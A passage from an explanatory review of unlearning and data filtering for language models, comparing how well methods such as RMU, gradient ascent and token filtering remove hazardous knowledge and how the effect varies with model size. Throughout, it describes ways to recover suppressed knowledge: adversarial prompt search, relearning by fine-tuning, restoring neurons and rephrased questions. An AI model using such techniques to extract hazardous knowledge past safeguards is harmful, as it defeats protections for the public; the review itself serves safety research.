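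The other check was an automated search for a prompt that would make the model answer anyway. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, whereas 2,500 steps on a copy treated with an early version of the method produced only gibberish. But Li and colleagues tried just one question from each subject and describe the experiment as qualitative.

Researchers still rank unlearning methods by multiple-choice accuracy. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) introduced a method called UUE. In tests on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, UUE scored lower than RMU on both parts of WMDP and slightly higher on MMLU. That makes it better by this measure, but a lower WMDP score does not establish that UUE removes more knowledge.

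### Facts that cannot be inferred from one another

In a relearning test, the extra training may itself teach the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024) rule this out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by using facts that are independent of each other, such as the birthdays of unrelated people. They applied unlearning to all the facts, then retrained the model on some and tested it on the rest. One person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, so if accuracy rises on the held-out facts, the information must still have been in the weights. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), Roger writes that the retraining should only make the model "try" to answer.

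The experiments tested three unlearning methods on Meta's Llama-3-8B: gradient ascent, RMU and training on incorrect facts. When the facts had been learned in pretraining and the unlearning was mild enough to leave other abilities largely intact, accuracy recovered to at least 88% of its original level with every method.

The 88% figure includes correct guesses. If a model scored 60% on a four-option test before unlearning, recovering 88% of its accuracy means scoring about 53%. Its lead over the 25% expected from guessing would have fallen from 35 points to 28, so unlearning would have permanently removed about a fifth of what the model knew. This is still a poor result for methods meant to delete the knowledge.

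Deeb and Roger also checked that their test detects knowledge known to be present. They taught a model invented pairs of names and birthdays by training one set of layers, then applied gradient ascent to different layers. The facts seemed to be gone, although the weights trained on them had not changed. The discussion under Roger's post confirms that the test recovered information in this case, and that the conclusion still held after a later correction to the study's data. RMU could fail in the same way, since it also leaves most layers unchanged.

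They also found that unlearning looked more robust when the model had learned the facts in a recent round of fine-tuning rather than in pretraining. Benchmarks built on invented people, such as TOFU, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for the knowledge a frontier developer wants to remove.

### Inside 23 unlearned models

Researchers who propose an unlearning method often publish the resulting model as a checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights. Shone and Dunlap examined public checkpoints that had unlearned the 1,987-question cybersecurity part of WMDP and concluded that most methods hide the knowledge.

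The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives the details in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Shone and Dunlap scored each checkpoint twice, first in the usual way, by letter, and then by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer. Some checkpoints scored close to 25% by letter, but in 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

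A model can rank the right text first without having the hazardous knowledge, because general knowledge rules out some wrong options. The questions it once got right are also probably easier than average. Testing a model that had never read about hacking would show how much of the result comes from these clues, but such a model is rarely available when the knowledge comes from pretraining.

The evidence from inside the models is harder to dismiss. In several checkpoints, Shone and Dunlap returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their pre-unlearning state, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Those neurons probably did not hold all the missing facts, since, according to 凤凰网, the companion study had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to erase each of 15 of the 18 facts it tested. Most of the recovered knowledge was presumably stored elsewhere all along.

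The methods hid the knowledge in two ways. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR blocked the answer near the output. The right answer seemed to form about halfway through the network, and later layers suppressed it. Training had strengthened a group of neurons that are active on all kinds of text. The increase was usually by a factor of 3 to 50, but in TAR it was several hundred.

The methods with the best letter scores instead disrupted the model's computation whenever it read about cybersecurity. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off. RMU's forget loss trains the model to do something very similar, since it pushes the model's internal state on every hazardous token toward one random target. Two methods of this kind, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the internal state in a consistent direction on cybersecurity text. (CUT is presumably the method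 that Li and colleagues first published and later revised into RMU.) When the researchers removed the shift, the right answer ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%.

If those percentages refer to the same questions as the count of 14, K-FADE and CUT are not among the 14, because the right answer ranked first less than half the time. Some of the nine checkpoints that seemed to have forgotten the knowledge would then also have kept much of it, and 14 would undercount the checkpoints that did.

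The figure of 460,000 neurons also indicates that the models were about the size of Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, which each have 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336). The experiment therefore appears to provide no direct evidence about models the size of Yi-34B.

### Recovery by asking differently

Retraining a model or changing its neurons requires access to its weights, or at least to a service that fine-tunes it. Users of a hosted frontier system usually have neither. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning for this situation, as a step companies could take before serving a model to the public.

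A study from Microsoft Research and the University of Massachusetts applied six unlearning methods to one model with 3 billion parameters, then recovered facts through questions alone. According to Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), the model could pass the standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3% of tests.

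That is the highest figure among the six methods, not their average, and we can't tell from a single small model how the rate changes with size. But the finding gives companies that keep their weights private one less reason to feel secure. It also fits the results from the 23 checkpoints, where just replacing the letters with the text of the answers changed the verdict on most.

### Doubts about the recovery tests

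Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that the evidence against unlearning is weak. Some tests add so much new information to the model that they reteach the knowledge, and results vary greatly across tasks.

The objection that relearning tests re-teach the knowledge applies to many of them, but much less to Deeb and Roger's, which they designed to avoid this problem. It doesn't apply to ranking answer texts, which involves no training. Results do vary between tasks, but this mostly weakens claims of removal, because a developer who claims that knowledge is gone needs every reasonable test to find none, while one clean recovery is enough to show that some of it remains.

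Some attempts to recover unlearned knowledge have failed. The LessWrong post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested whether unlearned models retain the knowledge but refuse to answer. Earlier interpretability work had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the residual stream, and that removing this direction stops the refusals. In a checkpoint called ILU-RMU, removing it did not bring back the biosecurity knowledge. The 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points on WMDP.

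This makes refusal an unlikely explanation for that checkpoint's low score. It doesn't rule out other kinds of hiding, such as the shift in K-FADE and CUT, which lies in a different direction and is unrelated to refusal. The experiment also worked on only one checkpoint. Under plain RMU, removing the refusal direction stopped only some of the refusals. IDK-AP had already eliminated refusals, with a rate of 0% compared with 98% for the original Llama model. The other three methods had left the models too damaged to test.

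### Methods built to last

ILU-RMU is one of a newer group of methods designed to make forgetting survive further training. ILU adds a term to an existing method, here RMU, so that later fine-tuning on other tasks does not undo the forgetting. TAR, one of the methods in the checkpoint study, has a similar aim and simulates attacks during training. But TAR was among the methods that blocked answers near the output, and it strengthened the blocking neurons more than any other method did. A model can resist retraining because the knowledge is gone or because the block is unusually strong, and it is hard to tell which from a relearning test.

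Deeb and Roger's method has the same weakness. If a model is very hard to fine-tune, the training may fail to make it try to answer correctly, and its accuracy will stay low even if the knowledge is still in its weights. They therefore describe their method as a contest in which the tester must look for the best attack. In the discussion under Roger's post, the reply to this worry was that people could break every tamper-resistant technique that existed at the time, which was 2024, before ILU.

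In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to find the features that represent a hazardous subject, then train Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to suppress them. They call the change persistent because it is made in the weights and doesn't have to be reapplied each time the model runs, but this doesn't mean it would survive an attacker retraining the model.

The best results against relearning still come from the LACUNA models and from Guo and colleagues' edits to the lookup stage, all in models of up to 9 billion parameters. But those experiments targeted invented personal details and the sports that athletes play. Virology is a much larger subject, with many connections to knowledge a model should keep.

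*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that current methods for unlearning hazardous knowledge still fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning. It suggests that trained models are not organized in a way that allows such precise removal, and proposes filtering the training data as the more durable alternative.

### Whether the finding holds above 8 billion parameters

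The model size was 8 billion parameters in Deeb and Roger's work, 3 billion in the Microsoft team's, and apparently 7 or 8 billion for the 23 checkpoints. Li and colleagues' own results on larger models are favorable. A naive reading of these results would suggest that unlearning fails in small models and succeeds in large ones.

A better explanation is that the large models faced easier tests. RMU also passed the letter test and the linear probes on Zephyr-7B, but Deeb and Roger then found that it leaves most of the knowledge in place in a model of about the same size. Yi-34B's scores on the easier tests do not distinguish it from Zephyr-7B.

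The design of RMU gives a further reason to expect the same outcome. It changes three layers regardless of the model's depth. That is 9% of the 32 layers in Zephyr-7B but only 5% of the 60 in Yi-34B, so a larger share of Yi-34B's weights stays unchanged. It is therefore reasonable to infer, though not certain, that the negative finding for RMU extends to 34 billion parameters. The inference is weaker for methods that train every layer, and size may also affect how readily a model forgets.

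A direct check would take little compute, because Li and colleagues released their models and ranking the answer texts requires no training. The 1,987 cybersecurity questions have four answers each, so the check would take about 8,000 short passes through the unlearned Yi-34B. If the right answers still ranked first about as often as in the original model, the letter scores would have been as misleading at 34 billion parameters as they were at 7 or 8 billion. A low rank would be less conclusive, because models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT also ranked the right answers low until the researchers removed the shift.

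## Whether larger models are harder to make forget

Several research groups have run the same unlearning methods on models of different sizes. Some found that larger models keep more of what they should forget, and others found no consistent difference. Only Li and colleagues' test of RMU includes a model with more than 13 billion parameters.

Most of these studies use gradient ascent, SimNPO or both. Gradient ascent pushes down the probability of an unwanted answer however low it already is, which is one reason it so often ruins a model. SimNPO (Simple Negative Preference Optimization) eases off as the answer becomes improbable. If a is the average log probability per token of the unwanted answer, the loss in its simplest form is

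L = −(2/β) log σ(−βa), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The slope of this loss with respect to a is 2σ(βa), which is 1 when the model is certain of the answer (a = 0) and approaches 0 as a falls. The constant β sets how quickly the slope shrinks. When the model gives each token of the answer a probability of about 14%, a = −2, and the slope is about 1% of its starting value with β = 2.5 but 90% with β = 0.1. With the smaller β, SimNPO therefore behaves much like gradient ascent with a correction for the answer's length.

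### Questions forgotten, biographies kept

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained four GPT-2-style models from scratch, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters. The training text was biographies of 10,000 invented people, along with questions and answers about half of them. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birthday, university and employer. The trained models scored around 80% on questions about the other half, so they had learned to extract facts from biographies.

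Krishnan and colleagues then had the models unlearn one kind of fact, such as employers, for a sixth of the people. The forget set contained only questions and answers. They tested the result by asking the questions again and by having the model complete a sentence from the biography. The gap between the two tests was wider in larger models, which stopped answering the questions but could still complete more of the biographies correctly. This happened with both gradient ascent and SimNPO (with β = 0.1). When they instead trained the models to reply "I don't know", biography completion never fell below 98%.

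Part of the widening may come from the training settings. After a search, the researchers used a learning rate 2.5 times lower for the two larger models than for the two smaller ones, and gave the retain set more weight. Gentler training would leave more of the biographies intact, but it should also have preserved more of the question answering. It did not, so the settings probably don't explain the whole effect.

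### Facts the model has seen more often

The same experiment tested whether repetition makes a fact harder to remove. The biographies of some people appeared ten times as often in training as those of others. After the 20-million-parameter model unlearned employers, its question scores fell below 20% for both groups, but its biography completion rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the people it had seen more often. Frequent facts were harder to unlearn at all four model sizes.

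To check this on real knowledge, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data is public. They counted how often the two parts of a fact appear within 200 tokens of each other. France and Paris appear together about 18 million times, and Aruba and Oranjestad about 44,000 times. For the same loss of general ability, unlearning removed rare facts more thoroughly than frequent ones. In some cases, the model stopped giving a frequent fact in its answers, but its score when judging the same fact true or false stayed at 99% or higher. This is evidence that frequency also matters in a much larger model, but the test covered only one model size, so it can't show whether the effect grows with size.

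In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) varied both the popularity of the facts and the size of the model. They ranked 11,600 questions about real facts by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and used the top and bottom 10% as two forget sets. They fine-tuned Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on all the questions, then unlearned one set at a time. For the popular questions, the table shows how much of the correct answers the models still reproduced. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and NPO is the method that SimNPO simplifies.

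| Popular facts | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45.6% | 81.6% | 100.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0% | 8.7% | 19.1% |
| GradDiff | 32.5% | 52.5% | 99.8% |
| NPO | 12.9% | 53.5% | 41.1% |
| RMU | 35.4% | 53.2% | 88.2% |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts become harder to remove as models grow. But scores after unlearning rise steadily with model size only for GradDiff and RMU, and scores before unlearning rise too. RMU left 78%, 65% and 88% of the starting score across the three model sizes, so the share retained did not change steadily with size.

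"Harder to remove" also covers two different problems: failure to remove the facts and damage to what the model should retain. In the 8-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent left only 19% of the popular facts but 63% of the rare ones. Unlearning the popular facts did much more damage, though, lowering the retain-set score from 99% to 41%, compared with 87% after unlearning rare ones. With GradDiff, the popular facts stayed.

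These results are also very sensitive to the learning rate. In a test on the 8-billion-parameter model with a larger set of rare facts, the model kept 94% of the facts after gradient ascent at one learning rate but 2% at twice that rate, where the retain score also fell to 4%. The researchers appear to have used one learning rate for all three sizes, and a rate that suits one model may be too weak or too destructive for another. Results can also differ greatly between models of similar size. With the same settings, gradient ascent lowered the score on popular facts only from 91% to 85% for Gemma-7B, a Google model nearly the same size as the largest Llama.

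### More recall left after reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) also reports that larger models are harder to make forget. Its method, PURGE, trains a model to stop talking about a famous person. The developer compiles a list of 50 terms that describe the person, such as the titles of a novelist's books. The model writes several answers to each question, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains none of the terms and 0 otherwise.

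Researchers applied PURGE to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more it still recalled afterward on fill-in-the-blank tests, ordinary questions and adversarial prompts. General abilities stayed stable at every size.

But a final score is a poor measure of how hard a model is to make forget when the method removes so little. On Phi-3-Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, PURGE lowered the score on questions about the people the model was meant to forget from 52% to 42%. If about four fifths of the original recall remains, the final scores will mostly follow the initial ones, and larger models usually know more about famous people to begin with. The drop in score at each model size would be better evidence.

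### Similar forgetting at every size

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, found no such increase. They taught the 200 invented authors of the TOFU benchmark to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then had each model unlearn 10% of the material. Before unlearning, they fitted the models' scores with a power law,

score = C × Nᵏ,

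where N is the number of parameters. The exponent k was 0.269 for reproducing an answer to the original question and 0.111 for answering a paraphrase of it. Ten times the parameters therefore gives 10^0.269 ≈ 1.86 times the exact reproduction but only 10^0.111 ≈ 1.29 times the paraphrased recall. These exponents describe how models learn the authors, not how they forget them. The first trend also can't continue much further, because the score cannot exceed 1 and the largest model was already close to that.

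Di Gennaro and colleagues tested SimNPO and their own method, MASC, and found that the differences in recall between model sizes nearly disappeared after unlearning. For both methods and both kinds of question, the fitted exponents were between −0.04 and 0.02, so a tenfold increase in size would change the remaining recall by less than 10%. The fits were poor, as expected if there is no trend. Performance on the retained material, however, improved by a factor of about 1.4 for every tenfold increase in size.

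MASC's stopping rule may explain part of this result. At each position in an unwanted answer, MASC compares the original token with the model's ten most probable alternatives. The original counts as dominant if it has more than 70% of the eleven tokens' combined probability. Training stops once the original is dominant in no more than 47.5% of the positions checked. Since this limit doesn't depend on the model's size, MASC should bring large and small models to a similar level of forgetting. SimNPO has no such rule but gave nearly the same result, which makes the finding more convincing.

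Tang and Khanna (2026) report similar results in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, which tested six existing methods on TOFU with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The larger model reproduced less of the answers it was meant to forget under four methods and more under the other two. It kept more general ability under five of the six.

### What a TOFU score can show

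The TOFU results depend on ROUGE-L, which measures the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the same order in the model's answer. In one example from Di Gennaro and colleagues, the correct answer is "The author's name is Hina Ameen." After unlearning, the model answered "The full name is Aahan Ameerah." The name is wrong, but three of the six words match, so it scores about 0.5.

Larger models can get more of this undeserved credit. Before any training on the invented authors, the smallest Qwen model scored 0.20 on the original questions and the largest scored 0.43. After unlearning, the fitted curves put both at about 0.38 to 0.41. The smallest model therefore ended well above its score from before it learned about the authors, while the largest ended slightly below its own. By this comparison, the largest model forgot more.

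However, those initial scores are not an ideal baseline, because a model trained only on the retained authors would learn the style of the answers and might score higher. Llama-2-7B scored 0.40 when retrained this way. Without the same figure for every Qwen model, we can't tell whether equal scores mean equal forgetting.

TOFU also has a stricter measure called forget quality. It uses a statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) to compare how strongly the unlearned model and a retrained model prefer false versions of an answer to the true one. Suriyakumar and colleagues follow the convention that a p-value above 0.05 means there is no detectable difference between the two. In Tang and Khanna's comparison, none of the six existing methods reached a p-value of even 0.00001 at either model size. Unlearning therefore failed in both models by this standard, so the measure gives little evidence about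 which was harder to make forget.

TOFU's task is also narrow. Borisiuk and colleagues point out that its invented profiles don't reproduce how widely real facts vary in prevalence. The benchmark is useful for comparing methods under controlled conditions, but it leaves out the repetition that made facts harder to remove in OLMo-7B.

### When the direction changes with the model

The effect of model size can change direction even when the invented people and the tests stay the same. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The researchers fine-tuned the models on profiles of 60 invented people, including faces, fingerprints and documents, and then had them forget five of those people.

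One method changed only selected weights in the language part of the network. Before the change, every Qwen3-VL model recalled 98.6% of the five people's details. Afterward, the 2-billion-parameter model recalled 40%, the 4-billion model 45% and the 8-billion model 14%, which suggests that the largest was the easiest to make forget. But the 8-billion model also forgot the most about other people, recalling 64% of their details, compared with 94% for the 4-billion model.

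In LLaVA-1.5, another family, the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters both recalled 42% of the details after the same treatment. The larger model looked harder to make forget here because it was better at working out who a person was from an attribute, a record or an image (22% compared with 12%). Under gradient ascent, the smaller model looked harder to make forget. It still recalled 98% of the details, compared with 55% for the larger model, although the larger model also lost about a third of what it should have kept.

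Sun and colleagues conclude that the effect of size does not carry over from one architecture to another. The LLaVA results show that it can also depend on the method, even within a single model family. The models also lost different amounts of other knowledge, which makes them harder to compare. With longer training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model might have forgotten as much as the larger one and lost as much other knowledge. A fair test would tune each model until all had lost the same amount of the knowledge they were meant to keep, then compare how much of the forget set remained.

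### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Parameters | Where the knowledge came from | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues | 20 to 210 million | Training from scratch | Biographies survive better than answers to questions |
| Zaradoukas and colleagues | 0.5 to 3 billion | Pretraining | More recall remains |
| Borisiuk and colleagues | 1 to 8 billion | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Varies with the method |
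| Di Gennaro and colleagues | 0.5 to 7 billion | Fine-tuning | Similar recall remains, with less damage |
| Tang and Khanna | 3 and 8 billion | Fine-tuning | No consistent change in recall, usually less damage |
| Sun and colleagues | 2 to 13 billion | Fine-tuning | Varies with the model and method |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Krishnan and colleagues unlearned with questions and found the problem in larger models by asking for biographies. If they had only repeated the questions, the larger models would have seemed to forget at least as well as the smaller ones. Di Gennaro and colleagues also unlearned with questions, but they tested with the same questions and paraphrases of them. Their flat result doesn't rule out that larger models retain more knowledge that only another kind of prompt would reveal. The vision-language study found a similar gap between prompts.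 Its 8-billion-parameter Qwen model named an attribute of a forgotten person in 4% of cases but named the person from the attribute in 60%, counting only facts it had originally known in both directions.

The size ranges barely help to reconcile the findings. The largest model in the biography experiment has 210 million parameters, less than half as many as the smallest in the TOFU experiment. Above that size, the gap between questions and biographies might keep widening or level off, and the TOFU scores can't be used to tell which.

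The table also suggests that size matters more for knowledge from pretraining. Both studies that relied entirely on such knowledge found a problem that grew with model size, whereas those that added knowledge by fine-tuning found no consistent increase in how much of it remained after unlearning. But this pattern comes from only a handful of studies, which differ in many other ways, and the weakness in the PURGE comparison removes much of the support that one of them provides.

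### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

The popularity study comes close to directly comparing facts learned in pretraining with facts learned in fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 54% on the most popular 15% of questions but only 5% on the rarest 15%. It therefore learned nearly all the rare facts during fine-tuning, but already knew many of the popular ones from pretraining. After fine-tuning, it scored at least 97% on both groups. After unlearning with GradDiff, it retained 99.8% of the popular facts and 85% of the rare ones in the 10% forget sets.

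That difference could come from pretraining, or from popular facts having more connections to other things the model knows. In Deeb and Roger's relearning experiments on Llama-3-8B, unlearning looked more durable for facts learned in recent fine-tuning, which is separate evidence that it matters when a model learned a fact. Neither study tests whether the difference grows with size, because the smaller Llama models in the popularity study never learned the rare facts well, with the 1-billion-parameter model scoring only 16% on them after fine-tuning.

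To separate the two explanations, researchers could mix the same invented biographies into the pretraining data of one set of models and add them to another set by fine-tuning. Each set would need models of several sizes, equal recall before unlearning, and tests with more than one kind of prompt. Boglioni and colleagues have already mixed invented people into continued pretraining at 1 and 7 billion parameters, so the pretraining half of the experiment seems feasible at a useful scale.

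So far, the evidence that frequency makes facts harder to remove is stronger than the evidence that model size does. More frequent facts were harder to remove in models trained from scratch and in OLMo-7B, and the popularity study found either that they were harder to remove or that removing them had greater drawbacks. Larger models may be harder to make forget mainly because developers also train them on more text, in which common facts appear more often.

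### Steering a 70-billion-parameter model without changing it

Suriyakumar and colleagues avoid the difficulty of retraining a large model by leaving its weights alone. They fine-tune two copies of a smaller model, one on the forget set and one on the retain set. When the large model is about to choose a token, they adjust its probabilities with

log P(new) = log P(large) − α [log P(forget helper) − log P(retain helper)],

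where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model gives an invented author's birthplace a probability of 90%. If the forget helper gives it 82% and the retain helper 1.5%, the difference in log probability is about 4. With α = 1, the adjusted value is about 1.7%, before rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Tokens on which the helpers agree are unaffected apart from the rescaling.

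If the helpers were as large as the main model and trained on the same data, one with the forget set and one without it, α = 1 would reproduce the retrained model exactly. With smaller helpers, the correction is still exact if the differences between them are proportional to the differences between large models trained in the same two ways. This is itself an assumption about transfer, because it requires the forget set's effect on a small model to predict its effect on a large one.

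The researchers report that four H200 chips are enough to run the method on Llama-2-70B, but the unlearning evaluations they describe use Llama-2-13B with 7-billion-parameter helpers. On the BBC news task, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 36 on questions about the forget set and 44 on the retain set, about two points below the retrained model on each. This balance is much better than gradient ascent's, but the original weights still contain the articles, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the correction.

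The method also needs a helper model that was not trained on the forget set. An existing Llama model met this condition for the BBC articles, but the researchers left out a similar task on the Harry Potter books because they had no Llama-2 model trained without those books, and making one would have required pretraining from scratch.

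## Filtering knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering removes text on an unwanted subject from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it, whereas unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge. Perfect filtering would produce the retrained model that unlearning researchers treat as their gold standard, but real filters miss some of the targeted text and discard some harmless text. Although pretraining every model from scratch is expensive, researchers have trained filtered models at enough sizes to fit trends across model sizes.

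### Dropping documents or single tokens

In document filtering, a classifier scores every document in the corpus, and the developer discards those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more of the unwanted text but also more of the other text.

The trade-off is poor because subjects are mixed within documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to keep medicine out of a model while preserving its knowledge of biology. About 77% of the documents in their corpus of educational web pages contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier labeled 18% of documents as medical, but about half the tokens in those documents were not medical.

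Token filtering works within the document. In terms of the loss given earlier, training now minimizes

L = −Σ m × log p(token | the tokens before it),

where m is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. Take the sentence "She took ibuprofen for the pain and caught the train." With this change alone, which Rathi and Radford call loss masking, the model still reads "ibuprofen" on its way to predicting "train", but training never rewards it for predicting "ibuprofen". In the stricter version, removal, a placeholder also replaces the word, so the model never sees it.

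Filtering out individual tokens first requires labeling them. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder trained on a 9-billion-parameter Google model and selected 600 features that respond to medical text. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens with weaker activations. Labeling the whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier on a sample of the labels. Its labels differed from the original ones on about 11% of tokens.

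### Medicine removed at six model sizes

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and compared their losses on medical papers. They measured the compute slowdown, which is how many times more compute a filtered model takes than an unfiltered one to reach the same loss. The slowdown grew with model size and, at 1.8 billion parameters, reached about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. Roland and colleagues also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on removed subjects widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

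A slowdown can be converted to a model size because, at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model 84 times smaller (the square root of 7,000), with about 22 million parameters. For document filtering, the equivalent model has about 330 million parameters. Since 22 million is well below the smallest size in the main experiment, the figure of 7,000 appears to depend on extending the unfiltered curve beyond its measured range. The evidence that the slowdown grows is stronger than the evidence for its exact value.

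Loss is also a somewhat unfair test, since loss masking acts on it directly, so the 1.8-billion-parameter models were also tested on multiple-choice questions. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. They showed no noticeable decline in science and humanities subjects outside biology, and token filtering lowered biology scores only slightly. On free-form health questions commonly asked by the public, token filtering made answers at least ten times less likely to be correct. One filtered model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. Smaller models did too poorly on such tests even without filtering to allow a comparison, so the only evidence for the trend with size is from loss.

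A developer may still want the model to decline questions on the subject that was filtered out. After training to refuse health questions, the model with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much further training on medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. They used RMU, the method that scrambles internal states, as the unlearning baseline. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times. RMU started with by far the highest loss on medical text, about three times that of token removal, but most of the increase disappeared within a few training steps. As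 models grew, recovery took a smaller share of pretraining compute for every method, and this share fell fastest for RMU.

### Why the slowdown grows

Suppose that loss on the removed subject falls as a power of the training compute C, with

unfiltered loss = aC⁻ᵖ and filtered loss = bC⁻ᑫ.

Rathi and Radford found that q is smaller than p, so extra compute helps the filtered model less. Let C₀ be the compute with which an unfiltered model matches a filtered model trained with C. Setting the two losses equal gives

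aC₀⁻ᵖ = bC⁻ᑫ, so C₀ = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p),

and the slowdown is

C/C₀ = (b/a)^(1/p) × C^(1 − q/p).

Because q is smaller than p, the exponent 1 − q/p is positive and the slowdown keeps growing. C₀ also grows as long as q is above zero. The filtered model therefore falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, even as its knowledge of the removed subject keeps improving.

The table shows how far these two trends could diverge. It starts from the measured slowdown of 7,000 and assumes, for illustration, that q is half of p. The last column gives the size of the unfiltered model with the same loss on medical text, at 20 tokens per parameter.

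| Training compute of the filtered model | Slowdown | Equivalent unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁰ (1.8 billion parameters) | 7,000 | 22 million parameters |
| 4 × 10²² | 70,000 | 69 million |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | 700,000 | 220 million |
| 10²⁶ | 3.5 million | 490 million |

If p were 0.05 and q 0.025, each hundredfold increase in compute would lower the unfiltered loss by 21% and the filtered loss by 11%. By the last row, the filtered model predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model 22 times larger than the one it matched at the start, even though a 500-fold rise in the slowdown makes filtering look more effective. The last column matters more than the slowdown for a safety decision, because the harm a model can do depends on how much it has learned, not on how far it lags behind an unfiltered model.

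Real loss curves also flatten, since no model can predict text perfectly. If the filtered curve flattened at a higher loss than the unfiltered one, C₀ and the model's knowledge of the subject would both stop growing. The published experiments cover too short a range to show whether this happens.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering out hazardous biology in a larger experiment. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Training each model took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, nearly 60 times as many as the largest model in the medical experiment but still less than 1/4,000 of 10²⁶.

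The filter had two stages. A language model first compiled a list of terms from the 24,453 biology papers in the WMDP forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the corpus, went straight into the training data. A small classifier then screened the rest, and those it flagged as hazardous were discarded. The classifier stage added less than 1% to training compute. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9% in a final phase on selected text.

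O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biosecurity questions. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test that scored each answer's text without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models performed at chance on that test. On multiple choice, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal states when it processes hazardous text. General benchmarks showed no loss of ability outside biology.

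Filtering's main advantage over unlearning was durability. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and they report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier unlearning methods had. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, which matters more for systems with search.

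In the medical experiment, document filtering lasted only 1.5 times as long as RMU. The choice of filter may explain much of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more text than necessary so that they would not miss hazardous passages, whereas Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance false positives against false negatives. Medicine is also a far broader subject, and a document filter leaves traces of it throughout the corpus.

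O'Brien and colleagues also tested another group's models, trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behavior. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. Since all their models are the same size, the study can't show whether durability changes with scale.

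### Protein models restored for under $80

Larger attacks can undo filtering, at least in protein language models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Protein language models resemble text models, but their tokens are amino acids, and the ones in this study learned by filling in hidden parts of a sequence. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein.

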